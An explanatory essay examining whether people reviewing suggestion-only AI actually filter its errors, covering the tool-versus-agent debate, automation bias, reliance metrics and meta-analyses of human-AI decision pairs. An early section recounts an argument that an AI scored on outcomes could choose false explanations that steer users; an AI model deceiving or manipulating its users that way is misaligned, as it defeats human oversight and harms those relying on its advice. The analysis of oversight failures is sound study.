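# Whether suggestion-only AI leaves human decisions independent

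## Suggestion-only AI and the claim that people filter its errors

Suggestion-only AI recommends, scores or drafts, while a person makes the final decision. It differs from a system that acts by itself, such as a trading program that places its own orders.

In breast screening, for example, software reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and proposes a category on the scale radiologists use, which runs from a normal result to a strong suspicion of cancer. The radiologist looks at the same image and enters the final category. In court, a program may use a defendant's record to score the risk that he will miss his hearing or be arrested again, and the judge sees the score before deciding whether to release him. Someone at home might ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, read the answer, and then decide whether to take them.

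In each of these cases, nothing happens until a person acts. People often conclude that a model's errors and biases therefore do less harm than they would in a system that acts by itself, because the person is expected to filter out bad suggestions. A bias here is a consistent tilt in one direction, such as risk scores that run too high for one group of defendants.

The claim that people filter an AI's errors has a weak version and a strong one, which are easily confused. The weak version is that people will catch some errors. This seems hard to dispute, since a judge who sees a maximum risk score next to an empty criminal record will probably ask what went wrong. The strong version is that people catch enough errors for their decisions to remain their own, so a flawed model advising a competent person isn't much of a worry. That is a factual claim about how people respond to suggestions,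 and it could easily be wrong.

### Tool AI and its critics

Karnofsky (2012) gave an early and unusually explicit defence of suggestion-only AI, though he was writing about machines far more capable than any of these. Then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he criticised a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AI vastly more intelligent than humans in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his objections was that the institute had ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

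Tool and agent AIs both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises for the user what A is, what would probably follow from it, and which other actions also score well. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver can overrule it by changing the settings or ignoring the route. Karnofsky thought that practically all software already worked this way, that a very powerful AI could too, and that it would be "far more safe" in tool mode than as an agent.

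Karnofsky's argument rests on two claims, that a tool has no goal that tricking the user would serve and that the user can discard whatever it displays. He granted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. Being free to discard that answer protects the user only if they notice it is wrong, and Karnofsky doesn't argue that they will. The assumption is fairly safe for a driving route, since the driver often knows the town and finds out within the hour. A forum post that took up the distinction, *Tools versus agents*, also uses an example in which the bad option is easy to spot: an AI asked to prevent human suffering offers two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. An error is harder to spot in a mammogram category, where an answer that is wrong by one step looks a lot like the right one.

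The institute's reply disputed the assumption that people would notice the errors. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) argued that a user often cannot check an answer even when the program withholds nothing. If a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences. A more advanced system asked for a cure for cancer may return a DNA sequence whose protein no human can confirm will fold as promised. Requiring the plans to be understandable creates another problem, because the program then has to select among explanations by their effect on the listener. If its designers score it on how well things turn out, a false explanation that steers the listener to a "good" outcome can score better than a true one. Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" sounds like a safety property in English but stops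 sounding like one when somebody tries to write down the computation.

He also admitted that he had tried to work out what is gained, and how much, when a human approves an AI's suggestion, and had not got far. Karnofsky had no figure for the gain either.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues more bluntly that people may fail to catch a tool's errors. They may miss a dangerous answer because the summary leaves out the drawback or presents the plan in its most attractive light. Gwern also argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its recommendations before acting on them. If that is right, people check least when a tool is most reliable, because users of a system that errs once in a thousand cases learn from the other 999 that they needn't check. Gwern's example of people losing the ability to check is drivers who follow GPS directions.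 This poses a difficulty for Karnofsky, who used Google Maps as his model.

Gwern's better evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from moves the program proposed, but still added a good deal. By around 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from mistakes the humans introduced, some as trivial as a mouse slip. So the human went from useful to harmful while the rules stayed the same. This may not generalise far beyond chess, since a chess program can become so much stronger than any person that there is hardly anything left to correct.

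The rest of Gwern's case is economic. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time a decision takes, then no improvement in the software can make the process more than twice as fast, and a competitor who removes the reviewer wins. This argument bears on whether suggestion-only systems will last, not on how well people filter their errors while they do. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, one commenter said Gwern was winning on this point because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled having believed that the tool-agent distinction might explain why so few experts worried about AI, and said that he had since changed his view. That change concerned what experts thought, and he did not return to the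 question of whether users catch wrong answers.

### Doubts from people who want humans in charge

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a technology like others, that catastrophic loss of control is a speculative risk, and that human control will stay central to how organisations use AI. None of these arguments depends on a person approving each output, although they seem to fit the filtering claim. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such approval as an extreme form of oversight with a very limited role. In most settings, they argue, it gives up much of the benefit of automation, so either the human ends up approving outputs without real scrutiny or a less safe competitor without the human wins the market.

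A caseworker who studies every file as closely as before saves no time, so one who saves a lot of time has presumably stopped studying some of the files. This reasoning doesn't cover organisations that bring in AI to get better decisions rather than faster ones, and that want a full human review in addition to the AI's suggestion. Finding out whether their staff still do the full review once the suggestion is on the screen requires observing them at work.

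Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on safeguards around the decision: audits before and during use, monitoring that brings in a human when a system departs from expected behaviour, fail-safes, limits on what the system can access, and reversible actions. They agree with Gwern that in chess, a human working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it, but they expect few real-world tasks to become like that.

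Writers on policy and ethics have raised similar doubts. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites a 2020 paper by Koulu on human oversight in EU policy, which warned that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell". The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) says it could be disastrous to assume that any human in or near the loop can oversee a complex AI system. It also discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. His decision is a very strong example of a person filtering a system's error, but it is a single case.

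### Three senses of "independent"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "independent", which people use in at least three senses when they describe the final decision. *Prior judgment* means the person formed a view before seeing the suggestion. *Unrelated errors* means that knowing the AI got a case wrong gives no clue as to whether the person would get it wrong too. *Freedom to refuse* means nobody forces the person to accept the suggestion.

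An organisation can let staff reject an AI's suggestions by adding one sentence to a manual. It is much harder to ensure that their errors are unrelated to the AI's, and having them judge each case before seeing its suggestion does not guarantee this. A radiologist who writes down her reading before seeing the software's may still miss the same tumour because dense tissue hides it from both.

A radiologist can stop fewer of a program's errors when both find the same images difficult. Suppose each sorts 1,000 images into "cancer" and "no cancer". The program is wrong on 100 of them, and the radiologist working alone is wrong on 200. If their errors are unrelated, she would misread a fifth of the program's 100 failures, or 20 images, and could stop at most the other 80. If the same images are difficult for both, and she alone would misread 60 of the program's failures, she could stop at most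 40.

Being able to stop an error doesn't mean a person will stop it. In the version with unrelated errors, the radiologist and the program disagree on 260 images. Only the program is wrong on 80 of them, and only she is wrong on the other 180. If all she knows is that they disagree, the program is more likely to be right, by 180 to 80. So even if she has made a prior judgment, her errors are unrelated to the program's, and she is completely free to refuse its suggestions, she still has a decent reason to defer to it every time. To filter out its errors, she needs something in the image or the patient's history that shows her which of them is wrong. This perhaps makes it less surprising that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

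Freedom to refuse can also exist without either of the other two. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) write that advisory systems "advise [healthcare professionals] who then make decisions", then question whether this description is likely to be accurate. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who sees a patient with chest pain. She takes his history, examines him, gets an ECG and blood tests, and then consults the new AI system, as the department's guideline requires. Her employer has told her that it diagnoses better than the average cardiologist, and she believes it. It gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of condition B, and 11% for a group of rarer conditions, C to J, with a treatment for each. Condition A fits the symptoms well enough, so she settles on it and starts the treatment. But the patient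 has condition E, which makes that treatment very risky for him.

Nobody forced the clinician to accept the system's diagnosis. The decision is legally hers, and under ordinary negligence rules she may be at fault. But nothing in the story indicates that she reached a diagnosis before looking at the screen, and she repeated the system's error. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling the system might feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. Her authority to change the decision did not help the patient, though it is the kind of independence that is easiest to write into a rule. European data protection guidance, for example, calls for a reviewer with that authority.

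The story is hypothetical, so although it shows that a case can fit one sense but not another, it does not show how often this happens. The paper also does not discuss what follows from condition E being on the screen, somewhere in the last 11%. If the system's percentages are accurate, about 24 of every 100 patients with this readout do not have A, and a doctor who treats the top line as the answer will be wrong about all 24. Part of the error in the story therefore lies in how the doctor read the suggestion.

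### Anchoring, deference and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish several things that could have happened in the junior doctor's head. *Anchoring* is the pull of a number or answer seen first on later judgment. An anchored doctor still thinks the case through, but she starts from A and doesn't move far enough away from it. *Deference* is adopting the AI's answer because it is the AI's, with little or no checking. A doctor who defers doesn't think the case through at all. As the 180-to-80 arithmetic shows, that can be a sensible policy if she knows the system is usually better than she is, but it doesn't filter the AI's errors. The remedies also differ. Asking the doctor to write down a diagnosis before she sees the AI's answer might weaken an anchor, but it would do little if she has already decided to go with the AI.

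*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information. Holm and colleagues quote a definition in which users accept a computer's output as a shortcut that replaces their own watchful searching and thinking. They judge the bias to be quite prevalent in medicine, both in experiments and in practice. Heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system all make it more likely, and most of these conditions are routine in emergency departments. The known countermeasures reduce the bias but do not reliably remove it.

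Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, which is an error of *commission*, or to miss something because the system did not flag it, which is an error of *omission*. A writer using a spell-checker can make both errors, by accepting a "correction" to a word that was right or by overlooking a misspelling because it was not underlined. In mammography, the commission error is calling a healthy woman back because the software marked a harmless shadow, and the omission error is missing a tumour because the software left it unmarked.

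In one experiment on errors of commission, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so. The same pilots insisted in an interview that they would never shut down an engine on such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. Professionals' expectations of their own behavior are therefore weak evidence of how well they filter errors.

Omissions are harder to reconcile with the filtering claim than wrong suggestions are. The claim assumes that a person catches errors by accepting or rejecting each suggestion, but when the software misses a tumour, there may be no mark on the image to reject. Freedom to refuse suggestions doesn't help the radiologist find that tumour. They would have to search the image as if the software weren't there.

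### Algorithm aversion

People also err in the opposite direction through *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a human. People tend to forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, even when the algorithm makes fewer. The aversion seems stronger when the stakes are high or the task seems to need moral judgment or empathy. It is weaker towards systems that only advise than towards systems that decide, so suggestion-only AI should provoke it less than most systems do. The findings are mixed, and some studies report *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's advice over a human's.

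Aversion to a program's suggestions can look like independence. A judge who disregards every risk score avoids all of the program's errors but also loses whatever it got right, so her decisions are as good as they were before the court bought the software. A high rate of refusals is therefore poor evidence of filtering. Filtering means refusing wrong suggestions more often than right ones, and detecting it requires knowing which suggestions were wrong.

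## How to measure whether a person stops an AI's errors

Once researchers know which suggestions were right, they can sort every decision into four groups. The person kept a right suggestion, overturned a right one, kept a wrong one or corrected a wrong one. Only keeping a right suggestion or correcting a wrong one produces a right decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, turn this bookkeeping into an equation for joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. In slightly different symbols, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its right suggestions on which the person ends up right, and *s* the share of its wrong suggestions on which the person ends up right. Then:

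joint accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·s

This is true by definition for any person and any task. The AI alone scores *a*, so the pair beats it only if the errors the person corrects, (1 − a)·s, outnumber the right suggestions the person overturns, a·(1 − r).

### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 cases and is right in 800 of them. The person's final decision is correct in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and in half of those where it is wrong (r = 0.90, s = 0.50). She therefore overturns 80 right suggestions and corrects 100 wrong ones. Together they get 820 cases right, 20 more than the AI alone, although she fails to correct half of the AI's errors.

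Now suppose the AI is right on 980 of 1,000 cases and she overturns only 5% of its right suggestions, half the earlier rate. She loses 49 right answers this way. Even if she corrects all 20 wrong suggestions, the pair gets 951 right, fewer than the 980 the AI gets alone.

A person who corrects half of an AI's errors still lowers overall accuracy if they overturn more than 12.5% of its right suggestions when the AI is 80% accurate, 5.6% when it is 90% accurate, or about 1% when it is 98% accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a related limit for yes-or-no tasks, showing that if the person overrides the AI more than twice as often as it errs, the pair must do worse than the AI alone. For an AI that is 90% accurate, that limit is one override in every five suggestions.

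However, the override rate alone is weak evidence of whether a person stops an AI's errors. In Schoeffer and colleagues' example, an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person accepts seven of its suggestions. If she rejects the three wrong ones, all ten decisions are right. If she rejects three right ones, only four are. Her acceptance rate is 70% in both cases.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, predicts that the gap between what AI could achieve alone and what people achieve with it will widen as models improve. It attributes the gap to people wanting to contribute to decisions they are responsible for and underestimating how accurate the system is. The prediction assumes that people will keep overriding the AI at about their present rate. If they learn how accurate it is and stop overriding it, they will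 perform as well as the AI alone, but they will no longer stop any of its errors.

Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which a hospital or a court wouldn't do. If letting a wrong suggestion through does three times as much damage as overturning a right one, the reviewer who overturns 49 right answers is still worth having, provided she catches at least 17 of the 20 errors. The arithmetic shows that a reviewer of a very accurate system has to be very selective, but not that people should leave such a system alone.

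### Hotel reviews and birds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, found that human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It also describes an experiment that used the same design on two tasks and got very different results. On spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On naming birds from photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%.

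Out of 100 bird photographs, the AI got 27 wrong, and the person and AI together got 10 wrong. If people never overturned a right suggestion, they corrected 17 of the AI's 27 errors. For every right suggestion they did overturn, they must have corrected one more error to still get 90 right. So they corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63%. We can infer less from the hotel figures. People overturned right suggestions four more times than they corrected wrong ones, but they could have corrected none and overturned four, or corrected 20 and overturned 24.

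The bird result looks rather different in the original paper. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked 225 online workers to label 30 items each with help from a mock-up AI. The researchers fixed the AI's answers so that it was right on 22 of the 30 items (73%), but told participants it was 90% accurate. They put seven of its eight errors into two difficult groups of five items each. In the bird task, one group contained two species of wren and the other two species of woodpecker.

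One group of participants worked without the AI, a second saw its suggestions, and a third saw its suggestions plus, on the ten difficult items, a note giving the AI's failure rate on items of that type (for example, that it confused these two classes 80% of the time). The 69% and 90% figures appear to come from the third group, since Cabrera and colleagues report that this group beat people working alone by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds. Seven of the AI's eight errors came with one of these notes. People who saw only the suggestions didn't do significantly better on birds than people without the AI.

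The bird result is therefore decent evidence that people can correct most of an AI's errors when somebody has told them where the errors are, but much weaker evidence that they find the errors by themselves. The study was also small, with 25 people per condition before exclusions, and the interval around the 8-point gain runs from 0 to 16.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a different reason for the contrast, which is that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This seems plausible and fits a pattern they found across many experiments. But in a third task that Cabrera and colleagues ran, labelling satellite images, people alone scored about 90% against the AI's 73%, and neither the suggestions nor the notes significantly changed overall accuracy. Being better than the AI evidently didn't guarantee a gain there, perhaps because people who are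 already right nine times in ten have little to learn from a weaker adviser.

### Errors the person would have made anyway

The AI was wrong about the woodpeckers four times out of five, and people who saw only its suggestion did significantly worse on them than people who had no AI. They could tell the two species apart, but its suggestions led them to wrong answers. Measuring this harm takes more than counting the AI's errors in the final answers.

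Suppose an AI makes 100 wrong suggestions on yes-or-no questions and 60 of them become final decisions. The pass-through rate is 60%, and people are right on the other 40 cases. If the same people would have been right on 70 of the 100 cases without the AI, they got 30 fewer right with it, so the harm on wrong-advice cases is 30 percentage points. If they would have been right on only 40 anyway, the harm is zero, even though the pass-through rate is still 60%.

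The relevant number is pass-through for a patient who wants to know how likely an error is to reach her, and harm for a hospital deciding whether the AI made its doctors worse. To calculate harm, researchers need unaided answers to compare against, either from a separate group that never sees the AI's suggestions or from people who answer before seeing them.

Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice shows who changed their mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance narrowly, as starting with the right answer and switching after seeing wrong advice. If a person's first answer already matched the AI's, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares a traditional view, which counts accepting any wrong suggestion as overreliance, with a framework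 that also counts some switches from a wrong answer to a right one, which it calls "beneficial over-reliance". Because definitions differ, two studies can report very different rates of overreliance.

People who give an answer before they see the AI's suggestion may anchor on that answer. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that in many real decisions, people make no separate judgment before the suggestion appears. An experiment that requires one may make people look more independent than they are at work.

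*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets that also recorded how people decided without AI. Together they hold over 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and other matters. The AIs were right 77% of the time. Differences between the paper's estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. Because the AIs were usually right, accuracy rose overall, so an average improvement can occur even when advice does harm in the cases where the AI errs.

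When people in these datasets started out right and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 80% of the time. That figure leaves out the cases in which the person and the AI began with the same wrong answer. If people start out right on half of the AI's errors and keep their answer on 80% of those, they stop only 40% of its errors. The formula that Berger and colleagues use for joint accuracy accounts for this by including the person's own accuracy. It assumes that people whose answer matches the AI's don't change it, so the share of the AI's errors they stop can't exceed the share they would have got right unaided.

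### Weight of advice

Many decisions produce a number, such as a price or a probability, that is closer to the truth or further from it. For these, researchers often record a first estimate, show the advice, record a final estimate and calculate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an appraiser values a house at $300,000, sees that a program's estimate is $400,000, and settles on $340,000. She moved $40,000 of the $100,000 between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she had kept her own figure and 1 if she had adopted the program's.

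The formula measures how far the advice moved her, whether or not the move helped. If the house sells for $390,000, she went from $90,000 off to $50,000 off. If it sells for $310,000, she went from $10,000 off to $30,000 off. To find out whether she filters out bad advice, a researcher has to compare her weight of advice when the program's estimate is close to the truth with her weight when it is far off. An average of 0.4 could come from someone who moves 0.7 of the way towards good advice and 0.1 of the way towards bad, or from someone who moves 0.4 of the way towards all advice.

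The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. Yes-or-no questions have the same problem, because when a person agrees with the advice from the start, their answer doesn't show whether they relied on it.

### When it makes sense to defer

A reviewer may have good reason to let an AI's error through, even if doing so looks careless. The radiologist in the earlier example misreads 200 of 1,000 images, while the program misreads 100. If she knows nothing more about the case, she does best to side with the program whenever they disagree. This holds even if their errors are related, because the program's lead of 100 images comes entirely from the cases where they disagree. If they share 60 errors, the program is right in 140 of those cases and she is right in 40. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 20, and the split would be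 about 180 to 80.

A person who can't tell an AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones can do worse by overriding some of them than by accepting them all. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of such a person accepting 70% of the suggestions of an AI that is 70% accurate. Out of every 100 decisions, she accepts 49 correct suggestions and corrects 9 wrong ones by luck, so she gets 58 right. She would have gotten 70 right by accepting everything. She can never beat the AI on average, however often she overrides it.

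Deferring can make sense even for someone more accurate than the AI, if checking is tiring. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who trusts the AI and can either accept its suggestion or work out the case herself. She accepts whenever the AI's chance of being right exceeds her own minus a discount for effort. The discount is the burden of that effort divided by her personal stake in getting the answer right.

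Suppose a clerk values a right answer at $4, loses $1 for a wrong one, and finds checking as unpleasant as losing 50 cents. The discount is 0.50/5, or 10 percentage points. If she is right 85% of the time and the AI 80%, checking is worth $2.75 a case to her and accepting is worth $3.00. So she accepts the AI's answers, and the office gets five more wrong decisions per hundred than if she had checked. She weighed her payoffs correctly, but she has less at stake than the people whose cases she handles.

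Whatever the reason, a person who always defers has r = 1 and s = 0, and the joint accuracy is simply the AI's.

### What an ideal reviewer could achieve

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance as people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Researchers usually count how often people accepted wrong suggestions and rejected right ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this approach does not separate following the AI too often or too seldom from following it in the wrong cases.

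Their alternative starts from a *baseline*, the score of the better of two fixed policies: always following the AI or always following the person. Then they compute a *benchmark*, the score of an ideal reviewer who sees the case and both answers, knows from these how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the likelier one. The difference between the two scores is the most anyone could gain over the baseline by choosing between the two answers.

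If their errors are unrelated, the radiologist and the program are both right on 720 images, both wrong on 20, and disagree on 260. Always following the program gets 900 right, which is the baseline. If the images contain enough information to settle every disagreement, an ideal reviewer sides with the program on the 180 where it is right and with the radiologist on the other 80, and gets 980 right. A real reviewer might also side with the program 180 times but choose those cases at random. She would get about 149 of the 260 disagreements right, for a total of about 869, which is fewer than the program gets alone, even though she follows it exactly as often as the ideal reviewer does.

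Guo and colleagues call this shortfall *discrimination loss*, and the shortfall from following the AI at the wrong rate *reliance loss*. By the usual count, the random reviewer would have accepted about 75 wrong suggestions, including the 20 on images she also misread, and rejected about 55 right ones. A researcher could describe her as either overrelying or underrelying on the program. But her problem is that she can't tell which suggestions to accept, and advice to trust the program more or less wouldn't fix that.

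They applied the method to three published experiments. One, by Lai and Tan, used fake hotel reviews. Its AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even the ideal reviewer gained almost nothing from the human answers. Berger and colleagues put the accuracies at 87% for the AI and 51% for people. Nobody should expect a person working with the AI to beat the AI alone under those conditions, so the pairs' failure to do so is weak evidence about how people handle advice in general.

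Another experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from a law school admission test and an AI roughly as accurate as the participants. People with the AI beat the baseline in every condition but stayed well short of the benchmark. They followed the AI somewhat too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this explained very little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The benchmark in this analysis is generous because it assumes the ideal reviewer could have foreseen every outcome in the data, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

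In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start.

### Experiments that leave out what participants need

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers should judge participants against the best decision they could have made with the information they had. For example, a person who carries an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. If an experiment doesn't give participants enough information to work out the best decision, researchers can't conclude from its results that participants are biased. Hullman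 et al. examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

Their worked example is an imaginary study of flight booking. Participants see the details of a flight, an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and a percentage described as "the model's confidence in its prediction". They know that the AI is 80% accurate and that each bad booking decision costs them 50 cents. Participants who also see an explanation of the prediction follow wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

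But nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 50 flights in 1,000 are delayed, it correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 190 others, so a warning is right only about 17% of the time. If half of all flights are delayed, a warning is right 80% of the time. It is sensible to ignore the warning in the first case and follow it in the second. The confidence figure could have resolved this, but the wording leaves unclear what information it takes into account. Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants the delay rate, or showing them enough past flights with outcomes, and stating exactly how the scoring works.

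The criticism also applies to the bird experiment. Its participants believed that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was 73% accurate on the items they saw. Someone who expects to be right about 81% of the time and hears that the AI is right 90% of the time has good reason to follow its suggestions on woodpeckers. The AI did make participants less accurate, but that isn't evidence that they reasoned badly.

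Still, the criticism concerns explanations of behaviour, and errors can be counted without explaining them. If people with wrong advice do worse than comparable people without it, the advice did harm, whether they were biased or sensibly following a source they had been led to trust. Workplaces probably leave their staff short of information too. For example, few doctors are likely to have been told how often a program is wrong about patients like the one they are treating. An underspecified experiment can therefore measure pass-through and harm well, but it gives little support to a claim that people are irrational.

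### When many people consult the same model

All these measures apply to one person at a time. Organisations also rely on people catching each other's mistakes, as when a patient asks for a second opinion, and this works less well if everybody has consulted the same model.

Suppose that doctors working alone misdiagnose 20% of patients and that their errors are unrelated. They then start using a model that is right 90% of the time, and they make the correct diagnosis in 97% of the cases where the model is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. Each doctor's error rate falls to 8.7%. The table shows the chance that every doctor a patient consults is wrong, assuming the doctors differ only by chance in how they respond to the same suggestion.

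| Doctors consulted | All wrong, without AI | All wrong, using the same model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 8.7% |
| Two | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Three | 0.8% | 2.2% |

Each doctor has improved a great deal, but a second opinion now adds much less protection, and three doctors are more likely to all be wrong than before. This is because they share a model, and its errors mislead all of them on the same cases. If they used three models whose errors were unrelated, the chance that all three doctors were wrong would be under 0.1%.

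The example exaggerates the contrast, because people working without AI also tend to get the same cases wrong. Berger and colleagues looked at cases in which one person was right and the AI was wrong, then checked the answer of a second person who hadn't seen the AI's. The second person disagreed with the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Second opinions were therefore already weaker than the "without AI" column assumes, and a shared model adds to an existing problem. Berger and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who used language models came up with less varied ideas than people who didn't. This is consistent with a shared model making errors more alike, although similar ideas don't necessarily mean similar errors.

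Numerical estimates raise a similar problem. When many appraisers value a house separately, some are too high and others too low, and the average is usually more accurate than most of the individual figures. If they all consult a program that values the house $50,000 too high, and each moves 40% of the way towards that figure, their average ends up $20,000 too high even if it would otherwise have been exactly right. Adding more appraisers who use the same program would not reduce that error.

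## What the meta-analyses found about people and AI deciding together

Many experiments on suggestion-only AI report only overall scores with and without the AI, not the pass-through rate or the harm done when the advice is wrong. A meta-analysis averages such results across many experiments. The average can show whether advice helps in general, but it gives only indirect evidence of whether people filter out bad advice.

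### Three scores from every experiment

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper had to describe an original experiment and report three scores on the same task: the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. It also had to give enough detail to calculate how much participants' scores varied. Of the 5,126 papers found, 74 qualified. They described 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which yielded 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the evidence is almost entirely about suggestion-only AI.

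The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy, size of error or rated quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Because the standard deviation differs between experiments, the same g might mean a gap of two points in one and eight in another, and readers can't convert it into a number of errors without the original data.

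### Between the person and the AI

On average, people did better with AI than without it. This gain, called augmentation, was g = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.53 to 0.74. But the human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone. This difference, called synergy, averaged g = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Leaving out any single experiment or paper barely changed this result.

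Vaccaro and colleagues also compared the pairs with the worse of their two members, and the pairs scored 1.14 higher. So the typical pair scored between its two members, and much closer to the better one.

They conclude that, on the measures the researchers used, it would have been better to use either the person or the AI alone. That is right for somebody who knows in advance which of them is better each time. For somebody who doesn't, always using the person would have done worse than the pairs by 0.64, and always using the AI would have done worse by 0.30, although the interval for the AI runs from −0.03 to 0.62 and so includes zero.

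The augmentation figure may also be somewhat too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in favour of studies in which AI helped people, and they chose not to correct for it. They found no such signs for synergy.

The results depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In the 121 comparisons where the person was better, adding the AI improved on the person's performance by 0.46 (0.39 in a separate analysis of just these comparisons). In the other 249, where the AI was better, the pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 but better than the person alone by 0.74, so the AI's advice moved people about 58% of the way from their own level to the AI's.

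### What a loss against the AI implies

The −0.54 is evidence that people relied too little on the AI's right suggestions, whatever else contributed to the loss. Deference alone can't explain it, because people who accepted every suggestion would have matched the AI's score, giving a g of zero. To score lower than the AI, they must have overturned more right suggestions than they corrected wrong ones.

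These people may not have caught many errors, because very different reviewers can produce the same score, as with the fake hotel reviews. If an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the pair on 74%, the person may have accepted 90% of the AI's errors and rejected 10% of its correct suggestions, or accepted 50% of the errors and rejected 20% of the correct suggestions. A patient whose case the AI got wrong would much rather have the second kind of reviewer, but both would have the same score in a meta-analysis.

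Vaccaro and colleagues pooled right and wrong suggestions, so readers can't calculate a pass-through rate from their averages. In the comparisons where people alone outperformed the AI alone, working together improved results on average, but the AI may still have made people's decisions worse in the cases it got wrong.

The average results count against the claim that people reliably filter an AI's suggestions, at least where the AI does better than people do alone. If people had reliably corrected its errors and left its correct suggestions alone, people and AI together would have done better than the AI alone.

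### Decisions and drafts

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for features of the experiments that went with more or less synergy.

| Kind of experiment | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks, all | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Decisions with yes-or-no answers | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| Decisions among categories | 180 | +0.11 | −0.17 to 0.39 |
| Decisions with numerical answers | 24 | −0.81 | −1.20 to −0.43 |
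| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation shown | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| AI's confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

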